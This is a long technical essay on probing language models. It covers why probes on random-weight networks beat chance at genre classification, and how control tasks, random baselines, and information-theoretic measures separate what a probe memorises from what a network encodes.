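An untrained language model gives each word a random vector, but it uses the same vector for that word in every passage. A passage's averaged activations therefore reflect its word frequencies, which differ between genres. In the comparison network of Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, all of Mistral-7B's parameters are random, including the word vectors, but a probe on its averaged activations can still beat chance by using these frequency differences.

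### Word frequencies under random projection

Let fᵥ be the share of a passage's tokens that are word v, and gᵥ the same for another passage. Before the first layer, the two averaged activations are x = Σ fᵥeᵥ and y = Σ gᵥeᵥ, where eᵥ is the vector for word v. The squared distance between them is

|x − y|² = Σ (fᵥ − gᵥ)² |eᵥ|² + Σ (fᵤ − gᵤ)(fᵥ − gᵥ)(eᵤ · eᵥ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different words u and v.

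With random word vectors, both sums become simple. Each vector consists of 4,096 numbers from the same distribution, so all the vectors have nearly the same squared length, s. Two different random vectors are almost perpendicular. Their dot product is typically only about s/√4096, or s/64, and it is positive as often as negative, so the terms in the second sum mostly cancel. This leaves

|x − y|² ≈ s × Σ (fᵥ − gᵥ)²

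Apart from the constant factor s, the distance between two averaged activations is therefore close to the distance between the two passages' token frequencies. The averaging is a random projection, which compresses the frequencies of Mistral-7B's 32,000 tokens into 4,096 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between passages.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, gives the number of dimensions such a compression needs. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, state it as follows. Take any n points, in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. Some map into k dimensions keeps every squared distance between two of the points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε, provided that

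k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

With 3,238 generated texts and a tolerance of 20%, ln n is 8.083 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733, so k must be at least 32.33/0.01733, or about 1,865.

| Collection | Texts | Dimensions for 20% | Dimensions for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Mistral | 3,238 | 1,865 | 6,928 |
| CORE | 23,323 | 2,321 | 8,620 |

Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions are enough to keep changes in squared distance within 20% on both collections, but not within 10%. A 20% change in squared distance is about a 10% change in the distance itself. In the formula, the number of dimensions needed does not depend on vocabulary size and grows only with the logarithm of the number of texts, so CORE needs a quarter more dimensions than the other collection for seven times as many texts.

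The lemma guarantees only that a suitable map exists, whereas a random network is a single random draw. The proof also bounds the chance that a single draw fails, because it draws the map at random. When k meets the lemma's bound, a given pair of points falls outside the tolerance with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 − 1/n. For 3,238 texts, this guarantees only a 1 in 3,238 chance that a draw succeeds. With 4,096 dimensions, however, the same inequalities give an upper bound of about two in a billion on the probability that any of the 5.24 million pairs fails.

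These guarantees require the random numbers to be independent of one another and of the texts, with a mean of zero and equal variance. Dasgupta and Gupta discuss versions of the proof for normally distributed numbers and for numbers that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Trained word vectors do not meet these conditions, because training adjusts them to text. The map must also be linear, so the lemma covers the average before the first layer but not later averages. The lemma concerns only distances, so two genres that overlap in their word frequencies will also overlap after the projection.

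### Reading words back out of the average

Suppose a linear classifier on word frequencies gives each word v a weight aᵥ and scores a passage by Σ aᵥfᵥ, where fᵥ is the frequency of v in the passage. A probe on the random network with weights w = Σ aᵥeᵥ / s approximates this classifier. Its score w · x equals the classifier's score plus a random error, typically about ‖a‖‖f‖/64, where ‖a‖ and ‖f‖ are the lengths of the vectors of word weights and frequencies.

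In a passage of 200 different words, each word has a frequency of 1/200, or 0.005. The list f has length √200/200, about 0.07, so a probe for one of these words has an error of about 0.001. The probe can therefore detect the word, even though the other 199 words contribute to the same 4,096 numbers. In a passage of 4,096 different words, the error would be as large as the frequency.

Common words are much easier to detect than rare ones. If "the" makes up 6% of one passage and 4% of another, it contributes 0.02² = 0.0004 to the squared distance between their frequency lists. A word that occurs once in 200 tokens of the first passage and never in the second contributes 0.000025, a sixteenth as much. A random network's averages therefore mostly reflect how often a passage uses articles, pronouns, punctuation and line breaks. According to Biber and Conrad, these are also the features in which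 registers differ.

Random projections of word statistics also work in practice. In an example from the Python library scikit-learn, a random projection reduces the text features of a collection of newsgroup posts from 56,436 dimensions to 10,000 while roughly preserving the distances between posts.

### What random layers do to the average

If a token's state depends only on its word, so does the MLP's output. The MLP in effect replaces each word's random vector with another, so the average is still a sum of word vectors weighted by word frequency.

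A random MLP also keeps similar inputs similar. For the common type that sets negative values to zero (ReLU), Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, use a formula for this. If two inputs have cosine similarity ρ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors), the outputs of a wide random MLP without offsets have similarity

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

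Input similarities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become output similarities of 0.32, 0.61 and 0.91. The order is preserved, but even unrelated words become somewhat similar because all outputs share a component. In Mistral-7B's MLP, which instead multiplies two random projections of its input together, unrelated inputs give unrelated outputs.

Attention gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the tokens (after multiplying by further random matrices) to the current state. An earlier theory, *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), follows how alike a text's tokens become as they pass through random layers. Giorlandino and Goldt note that it assumes perfectly even weights, and they work out when this assumption holds. For very long texts they find a sharp threshold that depends on

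β = (standard deviation of the scores) / √(ln T)

where T is the number of tokens. For unrelated tokens of standard size the threshold is √2, or about 1.41. Below it, attention spreads over the whole text, and above it, attention settles on a few tokens that the random weights happen to favour.

Random weights are commonly drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a network as wide as Mistral-7B, this gives the attention scores a standard deviation of 4,096 × 0.02² = 1.64. For 200 tokens, β is then 1.64/2.30 = 0.71, well below the threshold. The attention weights are still uneven, since a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about five times the weight of an average one. But in the first layer the score depends only on the two words and the distance between them, so roughly the same words get more weight in every passage.

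Even attention does little harm to a mean-pooled probe. Without the residual path, attention would give every token in a passage the same state, which Giorlandino and Goldt call rank collapse and which makes a network untrainable. But a probe on the average only needs passages to differ, not the tokens within them, and the shared state still depends on which words the passage contains.

In a model like Mistral-7B, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If attention is perfectly even, the t-th token receives the average of the first t tokens, so early words have more influence on the averaged attention output. In a 200-token passage, the first token counts about 5.9 times (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200) as much as it would in a plain average, the hundredth 0.7 times, and the last 0.005 times. So even a random network records a little about word order, and it gives extra weight to the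 opening, where stories and letters often have their most recognisable phrases.

### The scale of the random weights

The larger the original word vector is compared with what the layers add, the more it matters in the residual stream. Suppose the word vectors also have entries of about 0.02. The first layer rescales its input to a standard size, spreads attention evenly over 200 unrelated tokens, and multiplies the result by two random matrices.

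| | Width | Size of word vector entries | Size of entries attention adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 768 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

In the random Mistral, the first attention step adds a context mixture about six times as large as the word's own vector. In the random GPT-2, the word's own vector is more than four times as large as the mixture, partly because the network is narrower and partly because GPT-2's initialisation shrinks the matrices that write to the residual stream. A probe on single tokens would therefore find word identity far more easily in GPT-2. This difference matters less for averaged activations, because both the word vectors and the context mixtures depend on the passage's word frequencies.

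Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues do not state the scale of their random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) copied the scale from the trained network, replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. On several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained one more closely than the same model did at the start of its training. Two random baselines for the same architecture can therefore give different scores.

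Averages from a random network may be nearly identical across passages, because all passages use the same common words. In ReLU networks, the shared component of the MLP outputs makes the averages even more alike. Standardising subtracts the mean from each dimension and scales up the remaining differences. Suppose one dimension of the average has a mean of 5.00 across passages and a standard deviation of 0.01. A passage with a value of 5.02 is only 0.4% above the mean, but its standardised value is 2.

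The probe can use this difference only if the averages are stored precisely enough to preserve it. Near 5, values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding the averages to bfloat16 would erase most of the variation in this example. An experimenter could then mistake a rounding problem for a lack of information in the random network.

### What random weights cannot supply

Training gives related words similar vectors, but random word vectors lack this similarity. In a random network, "wizard" is as unrelated to "sorcerer" as it is to "parliament", so a probe can use a word only if that word, or another that shares pieces with it, appeared in its training passages.

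Syntax is missing for a similar reason. Random attention may leave a trace of "they" in the state at "stir", but "we mix" leaves an unrelated trace, and nothing marks both as a verb with a pronoun for its subject. A probe could in principle use these traces, but it would have to learn each combination separately. Discourse structure, such as a reply that answers an earlier question, is even harder to detect because it spans sentences and its wording changes each time.

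Heap and colleagues found evidence that a random network's activations reflect individual words. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few components from a large learned set, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the randomised models, a component tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, components responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers. As a control, the researchers also gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. Written explanations of what the components respond to then predicted their activity little better than chance, because a word's vector no longer identified the word.

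In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use a control to test directly for similarity between related words. They ran each token in the vocabulary through a model by itself and recorded only whether each number in its hidden state was positive or negative. For each of up to 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they then measured how well the sign of a single dimension separates example words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

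| Model | Random weights | Trained | Concepts scoring 0.75 or more with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 |

Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the random scores above 0.5 to similarity between input vectors that survives random projection, and Mistral's higher score to its smaller vocabulary. The first explanation is doubtful. Each score is the best from thousands of dimensions, and in the trained models arbitrary lists of 50 words reach 0.63 to 0.65 by chance. Among the random models, only Mistral exceeds that range. If its word vectors are random too, they contain no similarity of meaning for the projection to preserve.

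Mistral's smaller vocabulary may also matter because fewer words are single tokens. This probably left some concepts with fewer examples, and short lists produce high scores by chance. With ten examples, about 8 of 4,096 random dimensions will have the same sign for all ten, which gives a score of about 0.75. The control is better evidence for what random networks lack. When the researchers searched random networks for concepts without using labels, they found only one group, which included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo".

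A small vocabulary could help a genre probe even when Mistral's weights are random. It splits rare words into pieces that also occur in other words, so training and test passages share more tokens. The random network also keeps the original tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which Mistral's developers fitted to real text.

A probe on a random network should therefore do well when genres differ in their frequent tokens, as code and prose do. It should do worse on pairs like opinion pieces and personal blogs, which share most of their vocabulary. Finke and colleagues also found that, for story labels, probes on re-initialised networks scored above chance but well below probes on the trained networks.

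Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, found the same contrast in two tasks on tweets. One group of tweets had contained emoticons, which the dataset's creators removed, and the other came from searches for particular subjects. A linear probe on GPT-2 with random weights told the groups apart with 86.9% accuracy, close to the 91.4% for the trained model. For telling positive from negative tweets within the second group, accuracy was only 57.8% with random weights, against 86.3% for the trained model.

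Positive and negative tweets about the same subjects share most of their words, and the few that reveal the sentiment vary from tweet to tweet. With only 300 training tweets, a probe on random vectors will have been trained on few of the revealing words in the test tweets. More training data might narrow the gap. The experiment also used GPT-2's standard classification set-up, which uses the last token's state instead of an average, so the exact figures may not carry over to mean-pooled genre probes.

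## What a linear classifier can fit by itself, and how control tasks measure it

A linear probe with thousands of weights can match the labels of its training passages even if those labels are random. Part of a probe's success may therefore come from its own training and not from anything the network computed. Researchers measure that part with control tasks, which were designed for single words and are hard to adapt to whole passages.

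### What training minimises

Logistic regression, a common linear probe, turns its totals for the K genres into probabilities. For a passage with averaged activations x, the probability of genre k is

pₖ(x) = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / [exp(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + exp(w_K · x + b_K)]

Training looks for the weights and offsets that minimise

½(|w₁|² + … + |w_K|²) + C × Σ −ln p(correct label of passage i)

where the sum runs over the training passages. This sum is the loss, which is small when the probe gives every correct label a high probability. The first part is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The constant C sets the balance between them, and a smaller C makes the penalty count for more. The defaults in scikit-learn's *scikits.learn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* are an L2 penalty and C = 1. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues kept the default settings for all their classifiers, apart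 from allowing up to 100,000 training steps.

Without the penalty, training might never converge. Once the probe classifies every training passage correctly, doubling all its weights and offsets makes it more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. The penalty stops this growth, but at C = 1 it does little to prevent memorising. A probe with all its weights at zero gives each of five genres a probability of 1/5, so its loss is ln 5 = 1.61 per passage, or about 4,170 in total for the 2,590 training chunks of the Mistral-generated collection.

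Memorising can add far less to the penalty than that. If each chunk's 4,096 standardised numbers were pure noise, weights with a squared length of about 2,590/(4,096 − 2,590) = 1.7 would be enough to give every training chunk a score of exactly +1 or −1 to match its label. These weights add less than 1 to the penalty. Real averages resemble one another more than noise does, so fitting arbitrary labels to them takes larger weights.

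### Cover's theorem

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. With two possible labels, N points have 2ᴺ labellings. If the points lie in d dimensions and the classifier has an offset, it can fit

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

of them, where "N−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N−1. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line.

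For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail give one label to two opposite corners and the other label to the remaining two, because no straight line can separate those pairs.

The share of labellings that a linear classifier can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 100% up to N = d + 1 and 50% at N = 2(d + 1). With thousands of dimensions, it falls steeply around that second point.

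| Training passages, 4,096 dimensions | Share of two-way labellings a linear classifier can fit |
|---|---|
| 2,590 (generated collection) | all |
| 4,097 | all |
| 8,194 | half |
| 18,660 (CORE) | less than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰ |

The same limit applies to five genres, because if the classifier can separate each genre from all the others, the correct genre always gets the highest total.

Perfect training accuracy on the generated collection is therefore not evidence that the activations encode genre, because the probe could reach it with real or shuffled labels, whether its inputs came from the trained network, the random network or pure noise. On CORE, perfect training accuracy would show that the labels are related to the texts, because the probe could almost never fit random labels perfectly.

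Real data can violate general position. If two identical chunks have different labels, no classifier can fit both. If the averages varied in only 1,000 independent directions, a linear classifier could fit every possible labeling of at most 1,001 chunks, down from 4,097.

Accuracy on held-out passages remains meaningful because the probe never trained on their labels. If the labels are random, what the probe memorised doesn't help it on the test set. Guessing the five genres in their actual proportions gives an accuracy of about 24% and a macro F1 of 0.20 on the generated collection. Memorising can raise the test score only if the test passages share something with particular training passages, such as a source text.

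### Control tasks for words

Words recur much more often than passages do. A probe can memorise a label for "the" from the training sentences and reuse it on the test sentences, so high accuracy on held-out sentences does not by itself rule out memorising.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech. The probe had to give each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. For example, "ran" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence.

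A control task assigns each word a fixed random tag, so grammatical information doesn't help predict it. The probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorise its tag. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
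|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large neural network do equally well on the real tags. But the neural network learns random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Hewitt and Liang made the neural probes more selective by shrinking them, training them on fewer sentences or penalising large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

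Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe on an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

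*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies the same idea to each layer of more recent language models. It also subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from that of a small neural network. A negative difference suggests that the neural network's extra capacity is used to memorise.

### Random labels, random weights and random vectors

A control task randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged, to estimate what the probe can memorise. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang as their inspiration, but what they call a control task is a random-network baseline, which keeps the real labels and randomises the network's weights. This baseline shows how much of the probe's score is available without training the language model.

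*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) describes another kind of control, which keeps the real labels but replaces the activations of BERT, an older transformer, with random numbers. Each of the 3,561 training examples and 1,527 test examples got 768 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as BERT's activations.

| Control | Input to the probe | Labels | What can raise the test score above chance |
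|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang's control task | Trained activations | Random, fixed for each word | Recognising words |
| Shuffled passage labels | Trained activations | Shuffled among passages | Nothing |
| Random-network baseline | Random-network activations | Real | Word frequencies and other surface statistics |
| Noise vectors | New random numbers for each example | Real | Nothing |

Noise vectors are a weak baseline because two occurrences of the same word get unrelated vectors, so the probe cannot even use word identity. Any embedding that lets a probe detect a few useful words will do better, including one from an untrained network.

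### Why shuffled labels say little about passages

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to use them for properties of sentences. The obvious control task for genre, shuffling the labels among the passages, brings the probe's test score down to chance, because passages rarely recur and the probe cannot reuse what it has memorised. Selectivity is then just its score on the real labels minus chance.

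In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on six language models to predict whether two countries share a border, then repeated the training ten times with shuffled labels. Accuracy was 81% to 87% with the real labels and 49% to 52% with the shuffled ones. Ranking the models by selectivity, the difference between these two accuracies, gives almost the same order as ranking them by real-label accuracy. The only change is that Word2Vec, an older model with fixed word vectors, moves ahead of BERT. This is due to a difference of two percentage points between their shuffled-label accuracies, both of which are close to chance.

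Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, rejected shuffling for a related reason. They studied small neural networks that solve physics equations, and looked in the activations for quantities such as the steepness of the solution at each point in space and time. These quantities vary smoothly from point to point, and so do the activations of almost any network that takes the points as inputs. Shuffling a quantity's values across the points destroys that smoothness. Every quantity they tested scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled versions, so the test could not separate what a network had learned from what any network would show. They instead compared the trained networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations.

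Shuffled genre labels have the same weakness, because shuffling breaks every connection between label and text, including the label's link to word frequencies. A label such as "has more commas than usual" would also pass the test easily, even though commas can be counted without a language model.

Shuffling the labels is still useful for checking the procedure. With shuffled labels and about 650 test chunks, accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the best of the roughly 2,400 results in the Mistral experiment could be five or six points above the average by chance. Running the whole search on shuffled labels would measure this inflation directly.

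### Random labels that a genre probe could learn

A better control for passages needs random labels that follow a rule, so that what the probe learns in training can apply to new passages. The designs below are proposals, not established tests.

One control task gives each of the 669 generated texts a random genre and labels all its chunks with that genre. If chunks are assigned to the training and test sets individually, a probe can score well by recognising which text a chunk came from. Splitting by text should bring the score down to chance. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the probe can gain from having chunks of the same text in both sets. This difference would probably overstate the gain in the real task, where chunks of the same text often have different genres.

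The prompts allow a similar test for subject matter. An experimenter could group them by subject, give each group a random genre label, and keep all chunks of a text on the same side of the train-test split. Above-chance accuracy would show that the probe can learn an arbitrary link between subject and label.

A third design ties the label to frequent words, which is closest to what Hewitt and Liang did. The experimenter picks a hundred or so common words and assigns each a random genre. Every passage then gets the genre of whichever of these words is most overrepresented in it, measured in standard deviations above the word's average frequency. Here is an invented passage, with three words from the list:

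| Word | Random genre | Frequency in the passage | Average | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | code | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| was | instructional | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| the | speech | 6.0% | 5.5% | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The passage counts as "instructional" because of the word "was", even if it is plainly a story. A probe can learn this rule and apply it to new passages, and its test score measures how well it learns arbitrary patterns in vocabulary.

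Suppose, for illustration, that a probe scores 0.98 on the real genres and 0.60 on these random labels. The difference would show that genre is easier for the probe than an arbitrary rule about single words, but not that the network learned genre. Genre changes the frequencies of hundreds of words at once, so it may just be an easier vocabulary rule. The random labels are also not fully independent of genre. Stories contain "was" more often than instructions do, so activations that reflect genre could help with the control task too. Averaging over several random assignments makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it does not remove the link to genre.

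### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang built their control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether this holds for GPT-2. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it should stay the same when random weights replace GPT-2's trained ones.

They compared two ordinary probes with their own method, which keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a set of vectors to put before the text so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag.

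| Accuracy on parts of speech | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Neural network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy dropped for all three methods when the weights were random. The two kinds of control also lead to different conclusions about prompting. On trained GPT-2, prompting is the least selective method: its accuracy is 19.8 points higher on real tags than on random ones, compared with 40.8 points for logistic regression. But on random GPT-2, it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that prompting learns very little by itself.

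In Hewitt and Liang's results, by contrast, the linear probe learned random tags slightly better on the untrained recurrent network (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). One likely reason is that their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. In both cases, control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the activations.

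On GPT-2 with random weights, logistic regression scores only three points higher on real tags than on random ones. With random word vectors, the probe has to memorise real tags word by word, as it does random tags.

This is a reason to run the control labels on both the trained network and the random one when probing for genre. If the trained network beats the random one by as much on arbitrary vocabulary labels as on genre, its activations may be easier for a linear probe to classify in general. A larger lead on genre would be better evidence that training helped with genre in particular.

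### Information and ease of reading

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of holding a probe back. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of H(T | R), however complex the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations containing the answer.

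They also question whether a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language includes memorising its words. They think random tags make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal probe is a lookup table.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mislabelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, and suggested that the probe itself was combining clues. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it gives a less misleading picture of what the activations contain.

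They accept that, under their definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so no information is lost. The same argument applies to genre. If no two passages have the same average activation, the average identifies the passage and so contains all the information the passage does about its genre. This holds for random networks as well as trained ones, so mutual information cannot distinguish them.

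In practice, Pimentel and colleagues' estimates depended on how easy the activations were to read. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of them. In Turkish it appeared to provide 0.13 bits less than fastText. The true difference cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary mapping with limited data, and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

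Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They write the probe's average loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + (how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities)

A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that fits the task closely. They also show that selectivity, when measured by loss instead of accuracy, has nearly the same error in theory as the comparison Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which changes the activations and keeps the labels.

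Their experiments support this less well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16 in English, French and Spanish. Correlations this low mean that the two criteria often rank probes differently. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because it is similar to the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion.

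In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer the claim about equal information with the example of an encrypted document. It contains the same information about its topic as the original, but hardly anyone could use it without the key. They therefore measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract. If the family is all linear classifiers, a trained network can have more usable information about genre than a random one, even when both have the same mutual information with genre.

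### Conditional probing

Researchers usually subtract a baseline's score from the score for the activations, which can hide a real contribution. Suppose some activations reveal a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word is ambiguous. A probe on these activations would do worse than a probe on the words alone, even though the activations contain the information that the words lack.

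Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe the baseline B and the activations R side by side, and subtract the score for the baseline by itself:

conditional score = score(B and R together) − score(B alone)

For genre, B could be a passage's word frequencies and R its averaged activations. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on each alone and 0.95 on both together. Subtracting B's score from R's gives 0, but the conditional score is 0.05, because adding the activations corrects some of the mistakes the probe makes with word frequencies alone.

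Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using each model's initial word vectors as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline's score, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. The conditional score showed that only the information already available from the word vectors faded, and that the information the network had added remained.

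In a task much like genre probing, they used a linear probe on mean-pooled vectors to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. Conditioning made little difference. On ELMo's first layer, ordinary subtraction gave 0.18 bits and conditioning gave 0.17, and on the second layer both gave 0.13. The task used short texts and only two labels, so genre may behave differently.

Combining two sets of inputs also makes it easier for the probe to overfit. Two 4,096-number vectors together have 8,192 dimensions, but the generated collection has only about 2,590 training chunks. The theory assumes that training finds the best probe in the family, which is harder with so few examples. A poor conditional score could therefore be due to overfitting rather than a lack of new information.

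### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits she needs.

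The online code is the version that is easier to run. Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, she uses log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block. For the next block, she uses −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

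The following invented example has 1,000 passages in five genres. The figures in brackets are the probabilities of the correct label.

| Block | Activations that are easy to learn from | Activations that are hard to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 passages | 232 bits (0.2) | 232 bits (0.2) |
| Next 400 | 61 bits (0.9) | 400 bits (0.5) |
| Last 500 | 37 bits (0.95) | 76 bits (0.9) |
| Total | 330 bits | 708 bits |

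By the last block, the two probes are nearly equally good, so their final accuracies could be almost the same. The second probe's total code is more than twice as long because it needed more examples to become that good. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. It gave similar results in their experiments.

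They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test on ELMo:

| Input and tags | Accuracy | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, real tags | 93.7% | 173 |
| Word vectors, random tags | 96.3% | 302 |
| First recurrent layer, real tags | 97.5% | 96 |
| First recurrent layer, random tags | 91.9% | 515 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, so selectivity was negative. This is probably because the probe can predict only one tag per word from a vector without context, which is enough for the random tags but not for the real tags of ambiguous words like "love". The code was still much longer for the random tags, since the probe had to learn them word by word. Code lengths changed little between ten probe designs, while accuracy on the word vectors was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the random ones.

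Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in its recurrent layers. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on the first recurrent layer was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the random network's online code was about 50% longer (294,000 bits, compared with 192,000).

Genre probes may show a similar pattern. A probe on a random network has to learn related words separately, so it should need more training passages than a probe on a trained network, even if it eventually scores nearly as well. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report scores only for probes trained on the full 80% training split, so their results can't show this difference. Measuring it would mostly require retraining the same probes on increasingly large subsets of that split, adding all of a text's chunks at once.

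## Testing a trained network against random ones

Random networks became a common comparison for probes after 2018, when two groups found them surprisingly hard to beat. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) used a small neural network to probe sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. One encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and its states were combined by maximum pooling. Every version of this encoder took the same trained word vectors as input, so only the layers above them were random in the untrained version.

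| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 56.0% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| Whether one word has replaced another | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 54.8% | 68.3% | 76.2% |

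Training made almost no difference for tense. Averaged word vectors are enough to recover it, because in 95% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Training made tree depth and clause order easier to recover, but individual words much harder. Oddly, the untrained encoder matched the trained one on the replaced-word task and easily beat averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues could only suggest that something in the architecture was responsible.

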